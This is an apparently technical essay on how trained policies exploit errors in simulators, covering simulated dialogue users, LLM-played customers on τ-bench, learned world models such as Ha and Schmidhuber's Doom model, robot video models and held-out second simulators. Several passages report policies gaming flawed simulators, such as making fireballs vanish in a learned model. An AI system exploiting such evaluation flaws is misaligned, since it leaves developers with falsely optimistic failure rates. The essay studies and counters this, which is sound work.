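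Handing over control can be a legitimate choice for a policy. In a driving simulator, for example, a competent backup driver might take over whenever the car leaves its lane. If the real car has the same backup, leaving the lane to hand over in a difficult situation may be the safest thing the policy can do. But if the backup exists only in the simulator, the policy will leave its lane on a real road and nobody will take over.

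### Simulated callers for a booking system

Dialogue researchers had already run a cross-test like the one in Waymax in 2005. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained strategies for a flight-booking system. The system has to find out and confirm where the user is flying from and to, and the date and time of the flight. At each turn it can ask for any of these details, confirm them explicitly ("Do you want to fly to London?") or confirm them implicitly by mentioning them in passing.

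The researchers built three simulated users from the same 697 recorded conversations between people and earlier booking systems:

- The Bigram model chooses each reply according to how often people gave it after the system's last action, and ignores everything before that.
- The Levin model allows only sensible pairs of question and answer.
- The Pietquin model adds a simple goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction.

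They trained one strategy on each user model. A conversation earned 25 points for each detail the system obtained and 25 for each one it confirmed, minus a point for every system action. Every trained strategy scored higher on its own user model than the four hand-written systems had scored in recorded conversations with real people. The Bigram strategy averaged 129.9, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-written system.

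When Schatzmann and colleagues tested the Bigram strategy on the Pietquin model, its score fell to 62.90, well below that of a good hand-written system. It also did much worse on the Levin model. The strategies trained on the two better models still did well on the Bigram model. All three strategies scored about the same there, so a developer with only that model could not have told the bad strategy from the good ones.

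The Bigram strategy failed because it often confirmed details implicitly, mentioning them in passing without asking anything. In the recordings, people had often replied to turns that contained such a confirmation, so the Bigram user replied too. The Bigram user could not learn that a confirmation alone does not necessarily call for an answer. The Pietquin user usually stayed silent, and the system then confirmed the same details for several turns, losing a point each time.

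The cross-test did not reveal another problem. All three strategies opened by asking for all four details at once, and on average they requested more than 90% of the details still missing, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. Real users would probably misunderstand such questions more often or hang up, but the simulated users did neither, so the better strategies' good scores may also be partly due to unrealistically cooperative users. Schatzmann and colleagues could not try the strategies on people, so they checked whether recorded conversations that resembled a trained strategy had gone better than others. The correlations were all weak, at 0.28 for the Pietquin strategy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for Bigram, which came last again.

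### When the new test is just harder

A lower score with a different simulated user does not prove that a policy exploited the one it was trained with. Lemon and Liu (2007) provide a useful check in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*. They trained four policies for a system that asks for three pieces of information, such as what kind of food the user wants. The simulated user was either cooperative, with replies modeled on recorded conversations, or uncooperative, choosing at random from all possible replies, including silence. Speech recognition was either fairly reliable (low noise) or less so (high noise). The score is the probability, in percent, that the results include what the user wanted, minus 5 points per turn.

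| Trained with | Cooperative, low noise | Cooperative, high noise | Uncooperative, low noise | Uncooperative, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.66 | 49.64 | 23.67 | 9.99 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 74.72 | 50.08 | 27.84 | 14.40 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 54.86 | 21.07 | 37.62 | 8.93 |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 54.48 | 25.36 | 39.37 | 10.22 |

The policy in the first row scored 73.66 in the conditions it was trained for and 9.99 in the hardest ones. Nearly all of that drop comes from the difficulty of the test, since the policy trained for the hardest conditions scored only 10.22 in them. Poor transfer explains more of the drop in the third column, where the first policy scored 23.67 and the one trained for those conditions scored 37.62.

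The Waymax result passes this check, since the policy trained under log playback had about a third as many collisions under log playback as the one trained with IDM. The 2005 result also passes, because the Pietquin strategy scored much higher on the Pietquin model than the Bigram strategy did.

A harsher simulator does not always produce a better policy. Training with high noise helped or made little difference in every test condition. Training with an uncooperative user lowered the score by nearly 20 points in tests with a cooperative user and low noise. Lemon and Liu nevertheless conclude that policies trained on uncooperative users do well with cooperative ones. That is true only in the sense that those policies score higher with cooperative users than with uncooperative ones.

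### Customers played by language models

Simulated users are now usually large language models (LLMs), the kind of software behind chatbots. The tested system is often an LLM too, an agent that talks to a customer and updates a company's database. In a widely used test called τ-bench, an LLM plays the customer according to written instructions, and the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state.

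Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same 165 airline and retail tasks to 451 people and to 31 simulated users. The agent, always GPT-5.2, failed in 36.4% of runs with people. It failed less often with most of the general-purpose LLMs as customers, and in 22.2% of runs with the most favorable one.

The simulated customers were easier to serve. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its turns, while people were polite in 15%, and only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give their order number and other details at the start, before the agent asked. But the agent did worse with four LLMs specially trained to imitate users or people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following complicated instructions. One of them sometimes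 began by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

The study did not train the agent, so the difference of up to 14 percentage points is an error of the simulated customers and does not measure how much larger that error would become if an agent trained with them. The people were also playing a role, and their judgments of failure often differed from the benchmark's. They judged 70.6% of the runs the benchmark marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be at best partly successful.

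Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that success rates with a simulated customer can be too low or too high. Their agent was GPT-4o, which they did not train themselves. GPT-4o also played the customer when they sorted retail tasks by difficulty. They picked three tasks at each of six levels, from those the agent never completed in five runs to those it always completed, so its average success rate with the simulated customer was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. The difference is small because larger differences at individual levels partly cancel out. With people, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of runs on the tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, and in 39.0% on those with a rate of 60%.

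Selection may partly explain the first difference. If the agent completes a task 20% of the time, it will fail that task five times in a row in about a third of cases, and the task's success rate will then look higher in any new test, with or without people. Selection can't explain the second difference. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent completed about 68% of all retail tasks, so a drift toward the average would have raised the success rate of tasks at the 60% level.

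The agent's success rate depended on which simulated customer or which group of people it served. On the full set of retail tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. With people, it was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of those with people, who more often caused the failure themselves. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore put too much effort into fixing errors that the agent makes on its own.

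### Training an assistant on simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant with each of two simulated users, keeping everything else the same. One user was an LLM instructed to play a person. The other was the same LLM, further trained on messages that real people had written to chatbots. Other LLMs rated each simulated conversation, and the assistant learned to get higher ratings.

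The assistant trained with the role-playing user earned higher ratings when tested with that same simulated user. But the improvement did not carry over to the 283 people who compared the assistants. They preferred it to the untrained assistant in 50.6% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. They preferred the assistant trained with the other simulated user in 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of comparisons with the one trained with the role-playing user.

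Suh and colleagues also swapped the simulated users and found the same asymmetry as in 2005. Assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with the user trained on real messages, while the assistant trained with that user also did well with the role-players. Using a larger LLM as the role-playing user did not improve training, but using a larger one as the user trained on real messages did. On a test built from real conversations, the resulting assistant beat the untrained one 67.9% of the time with a small simulated user and 75.0% with a large one. Unlike the comparison by people, that test draws on the same collection of conversations as the simulated user's training data, which may have given these assistants an advantage even though no conversation was used in both.

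This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that specially trained simulated users were among the least realistic. One of them, UserLM, was trained on real chatbot conversations by much the same method that Suh and colleagues used. The tasks may explain the difference. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about an order, while in open conversation a simulated user may only need to write as people do. A simulated user that works well for training one kind of assistant may therefore be a poor choice for testing another.

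Training with simulated users can also produce gains that hold with real people. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), UserRL, a 2025 training system by Qian and colleagues, used LLMs to simulate users in tasks such as travel planning and persuasion. The best version of a mid-sized model outperformed commercial models, and tests with real people confirmed the result. The survey's summary does not specify whether the automated tests used the same simulated users as the training.

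*MIMESIS* (2026) used different simulated users for training and evaluation. It trained a simulated user on human conversations and taught it 13 realistic patterns of behavior. Across eight environments, agents trained with this user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar user models. This is good evidence that the agents had not merely adapted to one simulated user. But the nine user models were not real customers either, and if all of them are more patient than real customers, an agent that depends on patience will do well with every one.

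## Policies trained inside learned world models

A *world model* is a neural network that replaces the whole environment, including the physics, the sensors and everybody in it, whereas a language model that plays a customer replaces only one participant. Developers train the world model on recordings to predict what happens next, and then train a policy on its predictions.

### From recordings to an environment

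Suppose developers have recorded many trips by the parcel robot. Each recorded step consists of a situation s, the robot's action a, and the situation s′ that followed. Training adjusts the network so that it gives a high probability to what actually followed, by minimizing

loss = −Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

P̂ is the probability the network assigns, and the sum runs over all recorded steps. To use the network as an environment, developers give it a starting situation and the policy's action, and draw the next situation from the predicted probabilities. The drawn situation becomes the input for the next step, so the network soon works entirely from its own predictions. Either the network must also predict failures or rewards, or a separate network must judge them.

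Errors accumulate because each prediction builds on the last. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, measured this by comparing a network's predicted videos of a robot arm with 200 recorded runs kept out of its training. On a standard measure of how different two images look, the average error was 0.047 for 128-frame predictions and 0.091 for 512-frame predictions.

Errors also grow in situations the recordings don't cover. If the recorded robot always slowed to 0.5 m/s before a curb, the recordings contain no examples of it reaching a curb at 2 m/s. The network still predicts what would happen at that speed, but the prediction depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

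Training a policy makes this worse, because it draws the policy toward the world model's errors in its favor and away from the others. Suppose the network wrongly predicts that the robot almost always gets over a curb at full speed. The policy tries this in the world model, saves time, gets no penalty and does it more often. If the network instead wrongly predicts that the robot will tip over, the policy keeps slowing down, and the error has little effect on its failure rate. As the policy improves, it may also spend more time in situations that the recordings lack.

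### Surviving in a model of Doom

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a scenario from the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. A run lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about 60 seconds, and the score is the number of steps the player survives. An average above 750 over 100 runs counts as solving the task.

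The system had three components:

- A compressor with 4,446,915 parameters turned each image into 64 numbers.
- A predictor with 1,678,785 parameters and a memory of earlier steps took these numbers and the player's move. It output probabilities for the next 64 numbers and for the player's death.
- The policy, a linear formula with only 1,088 parameters, turned the 64 numbers and the contents of the predictor's memory into a move.

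Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of random play and trained the compressor and the predictor on them. They then improved the policy with an evolutionary algorithm, using only the predictor and no images, and tested the policy in the game.

In early experiments, the policy learned movements that, in some runs, kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball started to form, the policy could make it disappear by moving. These movements do not work in the actual game. The policy had access to the predictor's memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing all the internal states of a game engine. Training could therefore find movements that pushed the memory into a state in which no fireballs appeared.

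### Adding randomness

Their countermeasure was to make the world model more random. At each step the predictor offers several possible outcomes with different weights, such as one in which a monster fires and one in which it doesn't. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes the weight w_k of each outcome k:

new weight of k = w_k^(1/τ) / Σ_j w_j^(1/τ)

The temperature τ also multiplies the variance within each outcome. If firing has a weight of 0.1 and not firing has 0.9, the monster fires 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 13% at 1.15, 1.2% at 0.5, and about 1 time in 3.5 billion at 0.1.

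Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and compared the scores in the world model with the scores over 100 runs in the game.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
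| Best earlier entry on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

If the ± values are standard deviations over 100 runs, then at a temperature of 0.1 the policy probably failed in about 1% of simulated runs, and it failed in every run of the real game. If 99 simulated runs had lasted the full 2,100 steps and one had ended at step 700, the average would be 2,086 and the standard deviation 140, exactly as in the table. In the real game, the standard deviation was only 58, and a single run that lasted to the end would have raised it above 190.

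This policy also scored 17 steps lower than random play, but the difference has a standard error of about 12 and could be due to chance. The policy had learned nothing useful because at this temperature the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. A policy that stood still would presumably have scored just as well in the world model. The most extreme row of the table therefore shows a very large simulator error that the policy did not have to search for. The policy that made fireballs disappear is a better example of exploitation.

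At 1.15 the world model was harder than the game, and the policy did better in the game than in training. This is the pessimistic score mentioned in the section on optimization. The player still died in at least 48% of runs in the game, because the policy's average there was 1,008 steps short of the maximum and a death shortens a run by at most 2,100 steps.

Finding the right temperature required testing in the real game, because the temperature with the highest score in the world model, 0.1, was the worst of the five in the real game. Raising the temperature also can't correct for what the world model never learned. For instance, the world model did not keep track of the exact number of monsters, and a higher temperature makes their behavior less predictable without correcting their number.

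### Penalizing disagreement

Another countermeasure is to train several networks on the same recordings, each from a different random start. Where there are many recordings, the networks mostly agree. Elsewhere their predictions tend to differ, because nothing in the data forces them to extrapolate in the same way. The policy then trains on a reduced reward:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × u(s, a)

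Here u measures disagreement, such as the largest difference between any two networks' predictions, and λ determines how much it counts. Dann and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Chua and colleagues for such ensembles, and two 2020 papers for penalties on actions that deviate from the recorded data.

The penalty would give a guarantee if u were never smaller than the world model's true error. Imagine again a real run and a simulated run side by side. At each step, they separate with a probability of at most u, so

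real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + average total of u over a simulated run

A policy with a simulated failure rate of 1% and a total u of 0.02 would fail in at most 3% of real runs. Driving over unfamiliar curbs for ten steps, each with a u of 0.05, would raise that limit by 50 percentage points, so a sufficiently large λ teaches the policy to avoid such curbs.

But the networks can agree and still be wrong, because they all learn from the same recordings. If the robot's laser scanner can't detect glass and the recorded robot never hit a glass door, every network will predict a clear path through one. Their disagreement will be close to zero, so the policy will receive almost no penalty. Training can therefore still find shared errors that favor the policy. Ha and Schmidhuber likewise write that uncertainty estimates help to some extent but do not fully solve the problem.

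### Shorter runs and fresh recordings

Developers can also limit how far errors accumulate by starting each simulated run from a recorded situation and stopping it after k steps. By the bound derived earlier, the chance that the simulated run has diverged from a real one is at most 1 − (1 − e)^k, where e is the largest error in any single step. With e at 0.01, this bound is 4.9% after five steps and 63% after 100. Jiang and colleagues start some simulated runs close to the moments that decide whether a task succeeds, especially where the current policy has failed, so the video model doesn't have to predict the long approach before the robot reaches for an object.

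Short runs reduce the accumulation of errors but not the error in a single step. Even in the shortest run, a policy can exploit a curb that the simulated robot climbs too easily. Directly measuring how often the robot fails on a whole trip also requires full-length runs, in which the errors accumulate again.

Developers can address the cause more directly by collecting new real data. They run the improved policy in the real environment, add the recordings to the training data, update the world model and continue training the policy. Ha and Schmidhuber recommended this loop for harder tasks, though one round was enough for theirs. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), the robot-training method World-VLA-Loop updates its world model with runs from the latest policy because a world model that isn't updated fails most often in states that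 a changed policy visits.

Jiang and colleagues tested one round of updating the world model in LIBERO, a conventional simulator of robot-arm tasks that stood in for the real world. Each method could use 2,500 LIBERO runs per group of tasks. Theirs used 1,500 to train the world model and, after a first stage of policy training, 1,000 runs of the improved policy to update the model. The starting policy, trained to imitate one demonstration per task, succeeded in 40.5% of runs. Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO raised this to 44.6%, an earlier world-model method called WMPO to 50.9%, and their method to 69.5%. Besides the update, their method differs from WMPO in the design of its video model and the starting points of its runs, so the comparison can't show how much the fresh data contributed.

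Recordings of the current policy correct the world model's errors only in situations the policy visits. If the model wrongly predicts that curbs are dangerous and the policy already avoids them, new recordings won't correct the error. Such errors reduce performance but don't make the simulated failure rate too low. Rare failures are a bigger problem. If a failure occurs in one run out of 3,000, there is a 72% chance that 1,000 new recordings contain no example of it. Once the world model has been updated, further training changes the policy again and may lead it into situations that the new recordings don't cover either.

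### A simulator trained against its exploiters

Dann and colleagues' method, introduced earlier, trains the simulator against an opponent that looks for such situations deliberately. Its objective is

min over simulators M̂ of [max over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|]

V_π(M) is the return of policy π in the real environment M, and V_π(M̂) is its return in the simulator.

Searching through all policies takes too much computation, so the practical version trains a network, the critic, to tell real transitions from simulated ones. A data-collecting policy then receives a reward for reaching situations where the critic finds large errors. The resulting guarantee depends on a coverage constant κ, the largest factor by which any relevant policy visits a situation more often than the training data do. In the earlier example, curb edges made up 1% of the recorded steps and 10% of the steps taken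 by the policy that favored curbs. κ is therefore at least 10, and the same average error permits ten times the error in the policy's return. If a relevant policy visits situations missing from the data, κ is infinite and the guarantee does not apply.

In one test, this approach raised a simulated pendulum's average error from 0.055 to 0.076, but lowered the error from 0.178 to 0.081 in the regions where the pendulum is most sensitive. Someone choosing by average accuracy would have picked the other simulator.

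Dann and colleagues also tested policies trained in learned simulators. They trained one simulator with their method and a baseline simulator with ordinary prediction, each over one million steps in the real environment. They then trained a new policy in each simulator without further access to the real environment. The four tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, controlling a pendulum, and reaching for a target. Policies from the simulator built with their method came close to the best possible return in all four tasks, but policies from the baseline simulator failed to achieve meaningful performance in the last three.

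The "real" environment in these tests was the MuJoCo simulator, so the results involve no hardware. The baseline also collected its data differently, with a policy that sought high reward rather than large prediction errors, so its disadvantage may come partly from the data and partly from how the simulator learned. The published comparison gives the policies' returns in MuJoCo but not in the learned simulators, so it doesn't show how much those simulators overestimated returns. On a robot that acts 20 times per second, a million steps would take about 14 hours, much of it spent looking for situations that the simulator predicts badly.

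### Robots trained in generated video

The predictor in the Doom experiment had fewer than two million parameters. Researchers now train robot policies in video models that have hundreds of millions or billions of parameters and generate the images a robot's camera would record after each movement. The policies are usually *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

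Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, start with one image and an instruction such as "close the drawer". The policy chooses movements, and the video model generates the following images for up to 40 steps. GPT-4o then judges the video and gives a reward of 1 if the robot has completed the task and 0 otherwise. The policy makes eight attempts at each task, and training reinforces attempt k in proportion to

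(r_k − μ) / σ

where r_k is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards.

This formula gives false successes a lot of influence. If all eight attempts fail, the rewards are equal and training discards the group. But if the video model wrongly shows one attempt succeeding, or GPT-4o misjudges one as a success, that attempt gets a value of about 2.5. When four of eight attempts really succeed, each gets only about 1.

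Sharma and colleagues tested policies in the video model and on a real robot arm, running 50 trials per task on the robot. They also trained a policy in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator built to resemble the same robot setup.

| Policy | Video model | Open drawer | Close drawer | Eggplant into sink | Eggplant into basket | Average on robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 58% | 40% | 62% | 4% | 8% | 28.5% |
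| Then trained in the video model | 74% | 58% | 62% | 72% | 78% | 67.5% |
| Then trained in SIMPLER | – | 34% | 74% | 32% | 40% | 45% |

Training in the video model clearly helped on the real robot. But the rates in the first column come from a different set of tasks from the four on the robot, so the difference between the averages does not measure the video model's optimism. That difference is 58 − 28.5 = 29.5 percentage points for the imitation policy and 74 − 67.5 = 6.5 for the trained policy. The smaller difference does not show that training in the video model made its predictions more accurate, because the four robot tasks may have been unusually hard for the imitation policy.

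The comparison with SIMPLER is also imperfect. The policy trained in SIMPLER had the advantage of training on digital copies of the four test scenes, while the policy trained in the world model had not trained on these tasks. However, the SIMPLER policy also had a different reward, which gave partial credit for each step, because it completed most tasks too rarely to learn from a reward of 0 or 1.

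Sharma and colleagues then collected about 100 real runs per task and updated the video model with them. After further training in the updated model, the policy closed the drawer in 95% of trials. They also trained the original policy from an image of the test scene, without new real runs. That policy closed the drawer in every trial but generally got worse at the other tasks. They warn that policies could exploit physics that exist only in the generated video, and recommend rigorous safety checks before any safety-critical use.

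Other groups also report improvements on real robots. Jiang and colleagues ran 30 trials per task on two robot arms. Their method raised the average success rate from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on the other, while WMPO reached 64.5% and 18.9%. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from a world model raised the average on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. *World4RL* (2025) reports 93.3% over six tasks, with the robot and objects starting in the same position in all 20 trials of each task. *WorldSample* (2026) adds generated data to reinforcement learning on the robot itself, which raised the average on five tasks from 56% to 82%.

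These results show that errors in video models don't prevent useful training. They don't show how far a failure rate measured in the video model would be from the real one, because the main comparisons report success rates on the robot but not in the model. A policy's success rate on the robot can improve from 51% to 80% whether its rate in the video model was 82% or 99%.

The improvement isn't reliable either. In the WorldSample experiments, an earlier method called VLAW, which alternates between improving the policy and the world model, reached 64%, compared with 56% for training without generated data. But *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reproduced VLAW and found that performance declined. In one of its examples, the world model showed the robot lifting a cup and pouring out its contents, but in a conventional simulator the robot failed to pick up the cup.

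### Videos in which the robot succeeds anyway

Video models might show too few failures because their training data consist largely of demonstrations, and people who demonstrate a task mostly succeed. A model can therefore predict most demonstrations well by continuing the opening scene to a successful end, while making little use of the robot's movements. *MiraBench* (2026) gives an example in which the instruction described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the video model showed a perfect lift.

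In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a video model predicts success for movements that fail. They altered the movements in successful demonstrations, for example by opening the gripper too early, and carried them out to see which failed. On a real arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down, they collected 30 failures in two rounds of 15. A video model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations produced a final image closer to success than to failure in 27 of the 30 cases. Two copies of the model trained on a mixture of failed and successful variations did so in 10 and 12 cases.

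The LIBERO test had many more cases, with 484 failures and 1,196 successes in one group of tasks. The model tested there predicts how well a run will end, as a value between 0 and 1. Before the repair, it gave a value above 0.5 to 80% of the failures but only 69% of the successes. If a developer counted every value of 0.5 or below as a predicted failure, a policy that always failed would get a simulated failure rate of 20%, and one that always succeeded would get 31%. After the repair, these rates would be 70% and 38%. The failing policy would then correctly get the higher rate, but neither rate would be close to the true values of 100% and 0%.

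A model can miss few failures and still be untrustworthy. In another group of LIBERO tasks, the unrepaired model gave a high value to only 2.5% of failures, but it predicted failure almost every time and gave a high value to fewer than 1% of successes.

Xu and colleagues themselves chose how to change the movements, rather than training a policy to get high values from the model. Reinforcement learning would reward failing movements that the model mistakes for successes, so these missed failures could make up a larger share of a trained policy's movements than of the movements Xu and colleagues changed.

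## Evaluation in a simulator that training has not touched

Xu and colleagues took movements that had been tested in a video model, repeated them on a real arm or in a conventional simulator, and found failures that the model had missed. Developers can check an ordinary training simulator similarly by running the finished policy in a *held-out simulator*, one that had no influence on the policy's training, tuning or selection. The held-out simulator also has errors, but nobody has searched for a policy that exploits them.

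### Running the test

Suppose developers trained the parcel robot's policy in simulator A and want to test it in simulator B. They can proceed in four steps:

1. Set up B. They choose its physical parameters from measurements of the robot, and decide on the failure definition, the streets and the number of runs.
2. Freeze the policy. From this point on, no result from B may lead to more training or a different checkpoint.
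3. Match the robot and the task. Both simulators need the same masses, wheel sizes, sensor positions and delays, and the same rule for what counts as a collision.
4. Run the policy in both simulators and report both failure rates with confidence intervals.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested policies trained in learned simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, by running them in a separate model of the robot built in the physics engine MuJoCo. The researchers tried 108 combinations of friction, contact and joint settings on eight recorded episodes, and froze the best one before they had any held-out results or any policies to test. They also decided in advance that a published walking policy had to walk in the MuJoCo model, to guard against using a simulator in which nothing can walk. All the policies from simulators they had trained from scratch fell over or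 stood still. Simulators with lower prediction errors one and eight steps ahead did not reliably produce better walkers, and the ranking was partly reversed.

Matching the robot across simulators can be difficult. Isaac Gym, a simulator from Nvidia, sets the inertia of a motor's spinning parts to zero by default. According to *SKooP* (2026), the same setting in MuJoCo makes a four-legged robot fail, but none of the published test runs failed with a small positive value. A developer who copied the zero into MuJoCo might report a very high failure rate that had little to do with the policy.

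Being able to adjust B is also a risk. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes a legged robot whose feet drifted in MuJoCo under the default friction settings. Raising one of these settings sharply almost eliminated the drift and brought the error close to zero when the robot was supposed to stand still. The paper attributes the improvement to unrealistic traction. Adjusting B until the policy does well fits the simulator to the policy, so B is no longer held out. Shared software avoids some mismatches without such tuning. For example, the tools that accompany *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) use the same observation and control code in the second simulator as on the real robot.

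For the last step, suppose the parcel robot hits something in 11 of 10,000 runs in A and 33 of 10,000 in B. The failure rates are 0.11% and 0.33%, with 95% intervals of about 0.05% to 0.20% and 0.23% to 0.46%. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 runs in each simulator, the robot would probably have hit nothing in either, which would have put the upper bound at about 3% for both. The developers should also watch the 33 failed runs because, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes, a success rate does not show where or why a transfer failed.

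### What to hold out

A simulator has several parts, and developers can replace one and keep the others.

| Held-out part | Example for the parcel robot | What the test can reveal | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter ranges | Friction below the training range | Braking too late for a wet sidewalk | Contact rules, sensors, pedestrians |
| Other agents | Pedestrians who do not step aside | Reliance on other people's caution | Physics, sensors |
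| Sensor model | Errors in the robot's estimated position | Passing too close to lampposts | Physics, pedestrians |
| Physics engine | A different calculation of wheel contact | Climbing curbs that real wheels cannot | Robot description, streets, pedestrians |

Earlier sections described cross-tests with other drivers and simulated callers, and Stroeve's altimeter errors changed the sensor model. More training does not remove the need for such tests. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), driving policies trained with a simple reward among copies of themselves had almost no at-fault collisions among those copies, but they did much worse among drivers that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, even after 100 billion training steps.

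Replacing the physics engine can leave much of the simulator unchanged, because developers usually load the same robot description and the same streets into the new engine. They may also keep the rules of the environment. Box surfing in hide-and-seek depended on such a rule, so it would probably have worked in a different engine with the same rule. The best part to replace is the one the policy is most likely to depend on, which may not be the engine.

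The choice of second simulator can matter as much as the decision to use one. *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles* compared two driving simulators, the detailed CARLA and the much simpler Duckietown. Training in CARLA and testing in Duckietown roughly predicted how much performance would drop on a real vehicle. The reverse order was much less accurate, and neither order was reliable enough to replace real tests.

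### How much optimism a second simulator removes

In the earlier example, 1,000 policies all had a true failure rate of 1%, but the best of them in simulation had a simulated failure rate of 0.11%. The simulator's errors had a standard deviation of 0.3 in the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate, and the best policy's error was typically −0.97.

Now suppose the developer tests this winner in simulator B, whose errors are just as large and also average zero. Let ρ be the correlation between the two simulators' errors across policies. If the errors are jointly normal, each policy's error in B has two parts:

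error in B = ρ × error in A + √(1 − ρ²) × new error

The new error has a standard deviation of 0.3 and is independent of A. The developer chose the winner by its result in A alone, so the winner's new error is zero on average. The winner's expected error in B is therefore ρ × (−0.97), and its typical failure rate there is 1% × 10^(−0.97ρ).

| Correlation of errors | Typical error in B (logarithm) | Winner's rate in A | Winner's rate in B | Real rate |
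|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.11% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.25 | −0.24 | 0.11% | 0.57% | 1% |
| 0.5 | −0.49 | 0.11% | 0.33% | 1% |
| 0.75 | −0.73 | 0.11% | 0.19% | 1% |
| 1 | −0.97 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 1% |

If the two simulators' errors are independent, testing in the second removes all the optimism from the failure estimate on average. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it removes none, and the agreement between the two rates may look like confirmation. At a correlation of 0.5, the developer sees the failure rate triple in B and may think the test has exposed the problem, although the real rate is three times the rate in B.

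The developer can't infer the correlation from the result in B. At a correlation of 0.5, about two thirds of winners would have a rate in B between 0.18% and 0.6%. With independent errors, that range would be 0.5% to 2%, so a rate of 0.55% is compatible with both. Estimating the correlation requires policies whose real failure rates have been measured.

The calculation also assumes that B was not used to choose the winner. Suppose the developer instead runs all 1,000 policies in both simulators and keeps the one with the lowest average log failure rate. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.3/√2 = 0.21, and the winner typically has a failure rate of about 0.21% in each simulator. This is closer to the true rate of 1% than 0.11% is, but the developer no longer has an unused simulator that would give 1%.

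### Several engines, or a few real trials

Roboticists first used several simulators to find better controllers. Boeing and Bräunl (2012, *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*) evolved robot controllers in several physics simulators at once, to transfer them directly to a physical robot. A controller that exploits an error in one simulator will probably do badly in the others, so the search is less likely to keep it.

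*Bridging the Reality Gap* later applied this argument to Nao, a small humanoid robot, by using two simulators to evolve a ball kick. Each simulator was expected to expose behavior that exploited the other's weaknesses. The kick transferred to the real robot "with reasonable fidelity", which is encouraging but does not give a failure rate.

Koos and colleagues used the real robot as the second source of information. Their transferability approach searches for good movements in simulation and tries a few of them on the robot. They measure how far each real movement departs from the simulated one, and fit a statistical model that predicts this difference for movements not yet tried on the robot. The search then favors movements with a good simulated score and a small predicted difference. In one demonstration, they used motion capture to track a four-legged robot with eight motors, whose gait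 depended on only two numbers.

This approach addresses selection directly, because a movement is no longer selected for having a large error in its favor. It depends on whether a few real trials are enough to predict the error elsewhere, which is easier with two numbers than with the millions of parameters in a neural network. Because the search uses these trials, measuring the final gait's failure rate requires new ones.

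### Walking robots in a second engine

Isaac Gym can simulate thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and MuJoCo is slower but has a reputation for more accurate physics. Developers of legged robots therefore often train policies in Isaac Gym and test them in MuJoCo. In *Humanoid-Gym*, Gu, Wang and Chen (2024) published software for this and used it with two humanoid robots, 1.2 and 1.65 meters tall. During training in Isaac Gym, they varied friction from 0.1 to 2.0, the load by up to 5 kg either way, and the delay by up to 10 milliseconds. They then tested the policies in MuJoCo, on flat ground and on uneven terrain that differed significantly from the training terrain, before running them on the real robots.

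Gu and colleagues also calibrated MuJoCo against the real robot. They compared how a leg followed a regular swinging motion and how the left knee and ankle moved during five seconds of walking, and found that MuJoCo matched the real robot more closely than Isaac Gym did. They conclude that researchers without a robot can validate their policies in MuJoCo. They report that the policies succeeded on both terrains and transferred to both robots, but give no success rates for either engine or for the hardware. Similar joint movements are good evidence that the simulated motors are accurate, but weaker evidence about falls, which may depend on a kind of foot slip that did not occur in those five seconds.

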